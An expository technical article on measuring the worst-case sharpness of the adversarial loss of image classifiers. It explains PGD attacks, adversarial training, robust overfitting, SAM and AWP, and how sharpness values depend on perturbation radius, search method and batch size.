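# Measuring the sharpness of the adversarial loss under worst-case weight perturbations, and how the result depends on perturbation size

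## Background: adversarial inputs, weight space and flat minima

Worst-case sharpness measures how sensitive a trained neural network is to changes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers search for the small change to the weights that raises the network's loss the most, and record the increase. They first did this for the loss on ordinary inputs. Since about 2020 they have also done it for the adversarial loss, or robust loss, which is the loss on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Networks trained to resist such inputs do much better on their training examples than on new ones, and researchers hope that the shape of the loss around the weights helps explain why.

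### Weights, loss, gradient and Hessian

An image classifier is a function $f(x; w)$. The input $x$ is an image, given as a list of pixel values. The weights $w$ are a much longer list, often millions of numbers, that determine how the network turns pixels into a probability for each possible label. The weights are the coordinates of a point in weight space, and training moves that point.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For reference, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels has a loss of about 2.3. The loss on a set of examples is the average over the set.

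The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases on its own. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction, each computed from a small batch of examples. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the pixels, which the attacks described below use.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes curvature. For a small weight perturbation $v$, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$,

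$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v .$$

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the most curved direction. A step of length $r$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} r^2$, an approximation that holds only for small $r$.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

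An adversarial example is an input with a slight, deliberate change that makes a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how this can happen with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Each input changes only slightly, but the change in output grows with the number of inputs, and images have many pixels. The paper's linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. When the pixels were shifted the same way by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%.

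Most experiments on robust loss use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and bound the input perturbation $\delta$ by $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Such a change is hard for a person to notice but enough to make an unprotected network fail. For example, a face classifier in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) had 95.8% test accuracy, but its accuracy on 1,024 images fell to zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at almost exactly this bound.

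The usual way to search for a harmful $\delta$ is projected gradient ascent on the loss. The literature calls it projected gradient descent (PGD), because ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative. PGD starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeatedly takes a step uphill along the gradient of the loss. If a step leaves the region, PGD projects the result back to the nearest allowed point. For pixels under the bound above, each step adds a fixed amount times the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips every coordinate of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The same method works for weights, given a set of allowed weight changes.

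PGD returns the worst point it finds, which may not be the worst that exists, so a PGD figure is best read as a lower bound on the harm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak. Later attacks find more mistakes. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method reached 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same bound. Some of that difference may arise because AutoAttack also uses objectives other than cross-entropy.

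Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta; w),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Training alternates between the inner maximisation, which attacks each example, and the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked examples. In 2017 this method produced a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 published CIFAR-10 models at the same bound, and the most robust scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the harsher test, so the difference between the two robust figures, if anything, understates the progress.

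### Robust loss, robust error and robust overfitting

The quantity in square brackets, averaged over examples, is the robust loss. Robust error is a cruder measure, the share of examples that the network misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify, within the bound. A misclassified image adds the same amount to robust error whether the network gives the right label a probability of 0.2 or 0.0001, but its loss is 1.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) used PGD to measure robust loss and AutoAttack to measure robust error, because AutoAttack stops once it finds a mistake instead of maximizing the cross-entropy.

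Adversarial training has a persistent problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning one can usually train for as long as one likes without harming test performance. Rice and colleagues found that this fails for robustness. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its best robust test error, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The robust loss on training examples went on falling after that, while robust test error climbed to 51.4% by the end. The same happened on other image collections:

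| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training early was the best simple remedy they found. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer and more elaborate method that had seemed clearly better.

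Robust loss overfits more severely than robust error. Stutz and colleagues found that robust loss reached about 4 on test examples, well above the 2.3 of a classifier that assigns equal probability to every class. Most of this loss came from images that the network misclassified even without an attack, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

The resulting robust generalisation gap, the difference between training and test robustness, can be very large. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a network that, after 200 passes through the data, resisted attack on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images, whereas ordinary training leaves a gap of under 10 points. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) concluded from a theoretical analysis that some gap is inevitable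 but robust overfitting can be avoided. They proved that, under conditions on the data and the size of the perturbation, there are large networks that fit their adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still have a good robust test error. Many different weight settings can therefore fit the training set, some performing far better than others on new data, and it would be useful to identify the better ones from the weights.

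### Two landscapes, two kinds of adversary

The input loss landscape is the loss plotted against the image, with the weights fixed. The weight loss landscape is the loss plotted against the weights, with the examples either fixed or following a fixed rule.

A toy classifier with one input and one weight shows the difference. It gives the label "plus" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. There are two training examples, $x = 1$ labelled plus and $x = -1$ labelled minus, and training has stopped at $w = 4$. An attacker may move each input by up to 0.5, and the most harmful move is towards zero. The weight may move by up to 1, and the most harmful move is down to 3. The average loss is then:

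| | Inputs left alone | Inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| $w = 4$ | 0.018 | 0.127 |
| $w = 3$ | 0.049 | 0.201 |

The loss varies with the input across each row (the input landscape) and with the weights down each column (the weight landscape). The left column shows the clean loss and the right column the robust loss. The same weight change raises the clean loss by about 0.03 and the robust loss by 0.074, so a network's sharpness on clean loss does not necessarily indicate its sharpness on robust loss.

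An attacker can also choose a separate $\delta$ for every image, but all images share one set of weights, so the worst weight perturbation has to raise the average loss. This difference would appear in the toy example if the classifier also had a bias, a second trained number added to $wx$, that started at zero. Lowering the bias by 1 would raise the loss on the first example from 0.018 to 0.049 but cut the loss on the other to 0.007.

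The word "adversarial" can describe either the inputs or the weight change. Adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues perturbs the inputs and holds the weights fixed during the attack. Zheng, Zhang and Mao instead perturb the weights and use clean images in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*. Worst-case sharpness of the robust loss involves both kinds of perturbation, since it measures the effect of a harmful weight change on the loss for adversarial inputs. Someone could actually tamper with an image, whereas the weight perturbation is normally just a way of measuring sharpness.

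### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a "large connected region in weight-space where the error ...". They argued that weights at a flat minimum can be stated with less precision than those at a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe and, by the minimum-description-length principle, should generalise better. Their algorithm looked for weights surrounded by as large a box as possible within which the network's outputs hardly changed. On a small noisy classification task, ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, while ten trained for flatness ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

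That approach fixes a tolerable change and finds how big the box can be. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) instead fixed a small box and searched it for the highest clean loss. They wanted to know why networks trained on large batches of examples do worse on test data than networks trained on small ones. For one small CIFAR-10 network, their sharpness score was about 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training, with test accuracies of 80.0% and 77.3%. They also found that the loss around the sharp solutions rose steeply in only a small share of directions, around 5% of the space. A random change of weights can therefore raise the loss only slightly at a point where a well-chosen change raises it a lot.

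Sharpness accompanied poor generalisation in these experiments, but later work cast doubt on whether it was the cause. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the same generalisation gap. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes a later finding that the gap came from the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and disappeared once researchers adjusted that number.

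In 2020, training methods began to include a search for harmful weight changes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, which trains networks to have a low clean loss at the worst point within a radius $\rho$ of the current weights. SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. On CIFAR-100 this cut one network's test error from 18.8% to 16.5%. Zheng and colleagues independently developed much the same method, and *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) is an attempt at a more faithful implementation. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applied the idea to robust loss. Its method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the inputs, changes the weights to increase the loss on those inputs,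 and then makes the training update.

### Why flatness might help

All of this work builds on the idea that training and test examples define slightly different loss surfaces over the same weight space, so their minima are in slightly different places. Suppose the test surface is the training surface shifted sideways by 0.1. If the training loss is a parabola with curvature 100, the test loss at the training minimum is higher than the training loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$. At a flatter minimum with curvature 1, it is higher by only 0.005, a hundredth as much.

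This intuition needs to be tested. Real test surfaces need not be shifted copies of training surfaces. Even if they were, the shift might run along flat directions, and then sharpness in the worst direction would be a poor guide to the actual loss on new data. Also, many networks' weights can be rescaled without changing any predictions, but the rescaling changes some measures of sharpness. For clean loss, Foret and colleagues did prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within radius $\rho$, plus a term that grows with $\|w\|^2/\rho^2$. But that second term becomes large as the radius shrinks, so low sharpness at a very small radius guarantees little by itself.

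## What exactly is measured

Worst-case sharpness depends on several choices in its definition, so values from two studies with different definitions can differ greatly for the same network.

### The definition

For $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the robust loss at weights $w$ is

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i; w),\, y_i\big).$$

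Stutz and colleagues define worst-case and average-case sharpness as

$$S_{\max}(w) = \max_{v \in B_\xi(w)} L_{\text{rob}}(w+v) - L_{\text{rob}}(w), \qquad S_{\text{avg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L_{\text{rob}}(w+v)\big] - L_{\text{rob}}(w),$$

where $B_\xi(w)$ is the set of allowed weight perturbations and the expectation is over random draws from that set. Within each layer, $v$ may be at most $\xi$ times as long as the layer's weights, so $\xi = 0.01$ lets every layer move by 1% of its own length. They call both quantities "flatness", although higher values mean a sharper loss.

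Replacing $L_{\text{rob}}$ with the clean loss gives the older measures. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes them in this form, except that it draws its random perturbations from a Gaussian distribution, which has no hard size limit.

The trained weights need not be a minimum of the loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines clean-loss sharpness at arbitrary weights. The robust version must also allow arbitrary weights, because weights that minimise the loss on training examples rarely minimise it on test examples. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness reflects the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. Worst-case sharpness can't be negative, since $v = 0$ is always allowed, but average-case sharpness is negative when random changes lower the loss on average.

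### Why the reference loss is subtracted

Subtracting the second term removes the overall level of the loss. Without this subtraction, a network with a high robust loss would count as sharp even if its loss were the same at all nearby weights.

The loss at the trained weights still matters for judging a network. The baseline of Stutz and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain adversarial training and no early stopping, has a robust test loss of 3.91 and a worst-case sharpness of 6.48. Their AWP-trained network has a loss of 1.31 and a sharpness of 2.68. Adding loss and sharpness gives the highest loss that the search found near each network, about 10.4 for the baseline and 4.0 for the AWP network. The AWP network's loss at the worst nearby weights found is therefore about the same as the baseline's loss at its trained weights.

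A model can have low sharpness and high robust loss, because its loss can be high and still change little when the weights are perturbed. Of eight published CIFAR-10 models that Stutz and colleagues measured, the one with the lowest worst-case sharpness (0.07) had the highest robust loss (1.98). It misclassified only 15% of clean images, but its clean loss was 1.84 because its confidence was low even when its answers were correct.

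Both terms in the formula are estimates from a search. If the attack misses the worst inputs at the trained weights, the reference loss comes out too low and the sharpness too high. If the search misses the worst weights, the sharpness comes out too low. A loss found by PGD is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the difference between two such losses is not a lower bound on the sharpness, so the reference loss needs a thorough attack too.

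### One weight perturbation, many input perturbations

All examples share one $v$, while each has its own $\delta_i$. Sharing $v$ can limit how much the average loss rises, as it does in the toy classifier from the background section. Suppose the attacker may again move each input by 0.5, and the bias may change by 1. The robust loss starts at 0.127 on both examples. Lowering the bias by 1 raises it to 0.313 on one and cuts it to 0.049 on the other, so the average rises by only 0.054. If each example could have its own bias change, both losses would reach 0.313 and the average would rise by 0.186, more than three times as much.

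In practice, each weight perturbation is often shared by only some of the examples. Stutz and colleagues split their 1,000 examples into eight batches of up to 128, search for a separate perturbation on each batch, and average the results. If the search is exact, this average is at least as high as the value from one perturbation shared by all 1,000 examples, and splitting the batches further can raise the value but not lower it. Average-case sharpness has the same expected value whatever the batch size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* uses the term $m$-sharpness, where $m$ is the number of examples that share a perturbation, and notes that in earlier work on clean loss, worst-case sharpness tracked generalisation especially well when $m$ was small.

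The two searches can run simultaneously or alternately. Stutz and colleagues update $v$ and every $\delta_i$ together in each PGD step. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* and *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) both describe AWP as a method that alternates between the searches, keeping the attacked inputs fixed while the weights change.

The AWP paper calls the two maximisations "not exchangeable". This is true in the sense that the maximum over $v$ can't move inside the average, because every example would then get its own weight perturbation. But a search can still update $v$ and all the $\delta_i$ at once, because the definition is equivalent to a single maximum over all of them.

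A single pass of attacking the inputs and then perturbing the weights solves a different problem, because it finds the weight change that most increases the loss on inputs chosen against the original weights. One pass seems to be enough for training, since the AWP network reached 55.39% robust accuracy with one pass per update and more passes added little. Measuring sharpness, however, requires at least one more attack on the inputs after the weights have changed.

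### Why the adversarial inputs must be recomputed

The worst input for one set of weights may not be the worst for another. Suppose the toy classifier has $w = 0.5$ instead of 4, and the weight may again move by up to 1. At $w = 0.5$, the attacker raises the loss most by moving each input towards zero, which gives a robust loss of 0.576. The worst weight change takes $w$ to $-0.5$, where the classifier predicts the wrong label and the attacker raises the loss most by moving each input away from zero. The loss there is 0.826 on the old adversarial inputs and 1.137 on new ones. Reusing the old inputs therefore gives a rise of 0.25, less than half of the true 0.561. In the earlier example, where $w$ fell from 4 to 3, the worst inputs stayed the same, so reusing them would have given the correct rise.

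Reusing the adversarial inputs found at the trained weights can underestimate the rise in robust loss but can't overestimate it. The attacker could still choose those inputs after the weights change, so the loss on them can't exceed the robust loss at the new weights, and the two losses are equal at the trained weights.

Two early studies did not find that adversarial training flattened the weight landscape. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the loss around two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The networks' accuracies under attack were 0% and 44.71%, respectively, but both plots looked wide and flat, and the paper concluded that the weight landscape had no obvious relationship with robustness. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, took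 a normally trained network, generated one adversarial example per training image, and trained the network further on the clean and adversarial images together. They expected this to flatten the landscape, but the original network had the smoothest one.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attributes the lack of a clear pattern in two earlier groups' plots to the inputs they used. According to the paper, both groups generated adversarial examples on the original network and reused them throughout the plot, which would "severely underestimate the adversarial loss". The paper's own plots use a new PGD attack at every point, and they show that the landscape sharpened during adversarial training as the robust generalisation gap grew.

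This correction doesn't settle Prabhu and colleagues' question, because they compared adversarial training with ordinary training, while the AWP paper compared adversarially trained networks with one another. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, defined the plotted loss using the worst inputs for each set of perturbed weights. They still found that stronger attacks during training led to a sharper landscape, both in logistic regression and in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. Their proof for logistic regression applies only narrowly, because it requires the gradient to vanish on every example separately, which at finite weights can happen only if the attack is as large as the input vector. The ResNet-18 plots are better evidence, and they suggest that Prabhu and colleagues may have been right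 about the direction of the effect.

### Clean-loss sharpness

Clean-loss sharpness is a poor substitute for robust-loss sharpness, although the two landscapes are related because the robust loss is never below the clean loss at the same weights. Across the CIFAR-10 networks of Stutz and colleagues, average-case sharpness correlated with robust test loss at 0.85 when measured on the robust loss and at 0.27 when measured on the clean loss.

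Worst-case sharpness of the clean loss rose with robust overfitting during a single training run, but it was not clearly related to robustness across networks. Sharpness of the clean loss and sharpness of the robust loss can rank networks in opposite orders. A network trained with AutoAugment, a set of strong image distortions, was sharper than the AWP network on the clean loss (15.0 against 6.2) but flatter on the robust loss (0.69 against 2.68).

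### The largest Hessian eigenvalue

The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, describes worst-case sharpness only for very small perturbations around a minimum, and the loss can behave quite differently further out.

The value of $\lambda_{\max}$ also depends on the scale of the weights. Stutz and colleagues doubled and, separately, halved the weights of their baseline's convolutional layers. The predictions hardly changed, because normalisation layers later in the network cancel the scaling. But doubling the weights lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Worst-case sharpness stayed between 6.48 and 6.50, because the size of the perturbations it allows scales with the weights.

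Those eigenvalues are for the clean loss. The exact Hessian of the robust loss must account for how the worst-case input changes with the weights, which is hard to compute (*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, 2025). Existing diagnostics generally hold the adversarial examples fixed instead. This fixed-input loss equals the robust loss at the trained weights and never exceeds it elsewhere, so where both curvatures exist, the fixed-input curvature can underestimate the robust curvature but not overestimate it.

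### Loss plots and the AWP puzzle

A one-dimensional loss plot shows $g(\alpha) = L_{\text{rob}}(w + \alpha d)$, the robust loss along a line through the trained weights $w$. The direction $d$ is usually random, and each filter in it (a small block of convolutional weights) is rescaled to have the same norm as the matching filter in $w$. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that ten random directions gave curves of very similar shape. Each curve took about two hours to compute on one graphics card, compared with four days for a two-dimensional plot.

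Similar loss curves in random directions don't show that the loss is similar in the worst direction. In the same paper, random weight changes clearly raised the robust loss only when they were as large as the weights. A change chosen to increase the loss raised it much more at 0.5% of that size.

Plots are also hard to compare by eye. Stutz and colleagues trained one network with smaller batches and switched the optimiser to Adam for another. Both were more robust than the baseline, with robust errors of 58.2% and 57.5% against 62.8%, but their plots looked no flatter. The plots also depend on how the direction is scaled. The baseline looks flatter with filterwise than with layerwise scaling, mainly because the steps are shorter, averaging 21.5 in length instead of 33.1.

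The AWP network is the hardest to interpret. It looks flatter than the baseline along random directions but very sharp along directions found by searching for harmful weight changes, which is odd because it was trained to withstand such changes. Yet its measured worst-case sharpness is 2.68, well below the baseline's 6.48.

The difference in perturbation size probably explains part of the conflict. The plot along harmful directions extends to 2.5% of the length of the weights, but the measurement used a radius of 0.3% or less, so most of the plot lies outside the measured range. A network can be fairly flat close to its trained weights and steep further away. AWP training used perturbations of 1%, so the steep part may lie largely beyond the range used in training.

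The measurement only partly supports AWP, because seven other methods in the same comparison had lower worst-case sharpness without searching for harmful weight changes during training.

### What to report with a sharpness value

A sharpness value means little without the settings behind it. The main ones, besides the details of the search, are:

| Choice | Setting in Stutz and colleagues | Why it matters |
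|---|---|---|
| Data split | Test examples | Training and test sharpness can move in opposite directions |
| Number of examples | First 1,000 | A small sample may not represent the whole set |
| Batch size | 128 | It determines how many examples share a weight perturbation |
| Layers | Batch normalisation parameters excluded, biases treated as separate layers | Excluded weights can't contribute to the rise |
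| Input attack | $\varepsilon = 8/255$, inputs recomputed | Fixed inputs can hide part of the rise |
| Weight perturbation | Layerwise limit, $\xi$ | A larger region allows a larger rise |

Sharpness can differ depending on whether it is measured on training or test examples. The AWP paper plots the loss on training examples, while Stutz and colleagues mostly measure sharpness on test examples. When they repeated the average-case measurement on training examples, it still tracked robust test loss, but less closely. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) followed the average-case sharpness of the clean loss during training on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, it rose on test examples while falling on training examples. The sharpness of the robust loss may diverge in the same way.

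The report should also state the number of training runs, because a small difference between two networks may be due to chance. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their baseline, its worst-case sharpness was 5.1 instead of 6.49.

Every sharpness value should be reported with its radius. Their paper gives two radii for the same worst-case sharpness values, $\xi = 0.00075$ in the main text and $\xi = 0.003$ in the appendix, and the appendix appears to mix the two. It lists the baseline's worst-case sharpness as 21.05 on the clean loss and 6.49 on the robust loss. Adding the reference losses of 0.75 and 3.91 gives peaks of 21.8 and 10.4. At equal radius, the robust peak should be at least as high as the clean one, because the robust loss is never below the clean loss at the same weights. Either the two columns use different radii, or the search on the robust loss missed a peak at least twice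 as high as the one it found.

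## How the worst weight perturbation is found

Worst-case sharpness depends on the highest loss anywhere in a region with millions of dimensions. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real network, because the loss may have many separate peaks there and a gradient gives the slope at only one point. *Random Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

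Researchers therefore search the region and report the highest loss they find, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. For the clean loss, the sharpness value is also a lower bound, because the loss at the trained weights is known exactly. For the robust loss, the sharpness value is a lower bound only if the input attack at the trained weights is thorough. A low value can mean either that the network is flat or that the search was weak.

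### The joint search, step by step

Stutz and colleagues search for the weight perturbation and the input perturbations together, on one batch of up to 128 test images at a time:

1. Draw a random weight perturbation $v$ from the allowed region and a random $\delta$ for every image.
2. Run the perturbed images through the network with weights $w+v$, add up the losses, and compute the gradient of the total with respect to $v$ and every $\delta$.
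3. Rescale the weight gradient so that its part in each layer is as long as that layer's weights. Multiply it by 0.001 and add it to $v$.
4. Move each $\delta$ uphill along its own gradient. The group's other attacks change every pixel by 0.007, a little under 2/255, and the joint search presumably does the same.
5. Project both back to the allowed region. Clip each $\delta$ to the range from $-8/255$ to $8/255$, and shorten $v$ in any layer where it exceeds $\xi$ times the length of the weights.
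6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 20 iterations.
7. Do all of this from 10 random starts and keep the highest loss.

The rescaling in step 3 suits the layerwise limit. If the loss were linear in the weights, the worst perturbation would move each layer along its own gradient as far as the limit allows, however small that gradient was. Without rescaling, layers with small gradients would hardly move in 20 iterations.

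The search takes 200 gradient computations per batch, or 1,600 for the eight batches, and the attack at the trained weights takes the same number again. The step size of 0.001 is larger than the smaller of the paper's two radii, $\xi = 0.00075$, so nearly every step leaves the region and the projection returns the perturbation to the edge. This may do little harm because the worst point often lies on the edge, but steps this long can jump over a narrow peak. At the larger radius, $\xi = 0.003$, it takes three steps to get from the centre to the edge.

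The input attack is also weaker at the perturbed weights than at the trained weights, which makes the sharpness value too low. At the trained weights, Stutz and colleagues keep the worst of 10 attacks separately for each image. In the joint search, the images in a batch share $v$, so the same restart must be used for all of them. Holding $v$ fixed after the search and attacking the inputs again at full strength would correct this.

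### One gradient step

SAM's single step up the gradient is much cheaper. With $g$ the gradient of the loss on one batch, the perturbation is

$$v = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

*VASSO* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2025) describes the approximations behind this formula. The formula treats the loss as linear, so the steepest direction at the trained weights is taken as the worst direction throughout the region. It also estimates the gradient from a single batch. AWP also uses a short search.

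One gradient step can raise the loss much less than the worst perturbation of the same size. Let the loss be $50a^2 + 0.5b^2$, with trained weights $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and a radius of 0.1. The loss starts at 0.5 and the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so one step of length 0.1 leads to $(0, 1.1)$, where the loss is 0.605, a rise of 0.105. But the loss curves 100 times as strongly along $a$ as along $b$, and the worst allowed point is close to $(0.0995, 1.0101)$, where the loss has risen by about 0.505, about five times the rise from the gradient step.

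More steps from the same starting point wouldn't help. As long as $a$ is exactly zero, the gradient has no component along $a$, so the search never leaves that line. A random start solves this. Suppose the search starts at $(0.01, 1)$ and takes steps of length 0.05, with a projection after each:

| Steps taken | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.499 |

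In a real network, the gradient along the most curved direction is rarely exactly zero, but near a minimum it can be so small that a short search misses most of the rise in loss.

One-step values can also be the same for networks that differ in sharpness. If the loss were $0.5a^2 + 0.5b^2$, one step from $(0, 1)$ would again give a rise of 0.105, which this time would be the true maximum. The two losses get the same one-step value, although one is nearly five times as sharp as the other. The one-step value mostly measures slope, even where curvature matters more.

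Liu, Mai and colleagues tested the approximation on the clean loss of two networks trained on CIFAR-100. They compared the gradient at the trained weights with the gradient at the end of a SAM step. The two directions diverged markedly as the step grew from 0.01 to 0.10, so the initial gradient became a poorer guide. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights before the step led to a higher loss at larger radii. This comparison slightly favours the noise, because the noise and step together could move the weights further than the step alone. In the example above, though, a random start helps even within the same radius. One step of 0.1 from $(0.01, 1)$, projected back to the region, raises the loss by 0.351, more than three times as much as a step from the trained weights.

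### Why one step can be enough for training

In training, the perturbation only has to produce a useful weight update. SAM computes a new perturbation for every batch, thousands in all, so a steep direction that one update misses may show up in another. Researchers also judge SAM by the accuracy of the final network, not by how close each search came to the maximum.

A more exact search for the worst perturbation might not produce better networks. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón et al., 2026) cites earlier results in which SAM did significantly worse when it used the full training set, instead of a small batch, to find the perturbation. SAM's success is therefore not evidence that one step comes close to the true maximum.

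When measuring sharpness, any shortfall in the search lowers the measured value by the same amount. The shortfall can also differ between networks, as in the example, and then even their ranking by sharpness is unreliable.

### Letting the search set its own step size

With a fixed step size, a search may work well on one network and badly on another. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* avoids tuning it for each network by using Auto-PGD, a method first developed for attacking inputs. Auto-PGD adds three things to ordinary PGD:

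- It keeps the best point so far, so a bad step late in the search can't lower the result.
- It adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the previous one.
- At set checkpoints it tests whether the search is still making progress. If not, it halves the step size and returns to the best point.

The paper applies this search to the clean loss on 1,024 training images in eight batches, starting from a random perturbation. Each weight's update is proportional to its size, to match the elementwise limit. Twenty steps were typically enough. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the sharpness values did not visibly change when the search ran for 50, 100 or 200 steps.

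That test shows that the search had converged, but it may have reached only a local maximum, and only searches from other starting points can reveal a higher one. The test also covers only the clean loss. With the robust loss, the input perturbations also change during the search, so 20 steps may not be enough.

### How batch size changes the answer

The result also depends on how many examples share a weight perturbation, the $m$ in $m$-sharpness. Suppose two examples have losses $1 + w$ and $1 - w$, and the trained weight, $w = 0$, may change by up to 0.1. The average loss is 1 for any $w$, so a shared perturbation can't raise it. If each example gets its own worst-case perturbation, both losses rise by 0.1, and so does the average. Sharpness computed with a separate perturbation for each batch is likewise an average over several perturbed networks, so it can exceed the rise that any single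 perturbation would cause.

Cancellation is common in practice. Li and colleagues estimated that the batch gradients of a ResNet-18 had a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.01 to 0.1 during training on CIFAR-10. At such low ratios, a weight change that raises the loss on one batch can easily lower it on another. When they computed SAM's perturbation on a different random batch, SAM lost almost all of its advantage over ordinary training. The worst perturbation for one batch may therefore be a poor estimate of the worst for the whole dataset.

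Tan and colleagues derived the size of the effect for the one-step approximation, in which sharpness is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Let $S$ be this value on all $N$ examples and $S_{\text{rms}}$ its root mean square over random batches of size $B$. With $g_i$ the gradient on example $i$,

$$S_{\text{rms}}^2 - S^2 = \rho^2\, \frac{N-B}{B(N-1)}\, \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g_i\|^2\right)(1-c), \qquad c = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i\big\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2}.$$

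The coherence $c$ is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel completely. In the two-example case, where $N = 2$, $B = 1$ and $c = 0$, the formula gives $S_{\text{rms}} = 0.1$ and $S = 0$, as before. With a large dataset and almost complete cancellation, cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 would nearly triple the one-step value.

Multi-step searches seem to be less sensitive to $m$. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, changing $m$ from 128 to 16 altered the clean-loss values only slightly, for both ResNets and vision transformers. This is probably because the one-step formula uses only the slope, while a multi-step search also uses curvature, which may vary less from batch to batch.

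### Is $m$-sharpness well defined?

Li and colleagues object that $m$-sharpness can be "ill-posed", because it depends on how the data are divided into batches. They give an example with four losses: $w$, $-w$, $-w^2$ and $w^2$. At $w = 0$ with a radius of 0.1, the possible divisions into pairs give these values:

| Batches | Average rise |
|---|---|
| $\{w, -w\}$ and $\{-w^2, w^2\}$ | 0 |
| $\{w, -w^2\}$ and $\{-w, w^2\}$ | 0.05 |
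| $\{w, w^2\}$ and $\{-w, -w^2\}$ | 0.05 |

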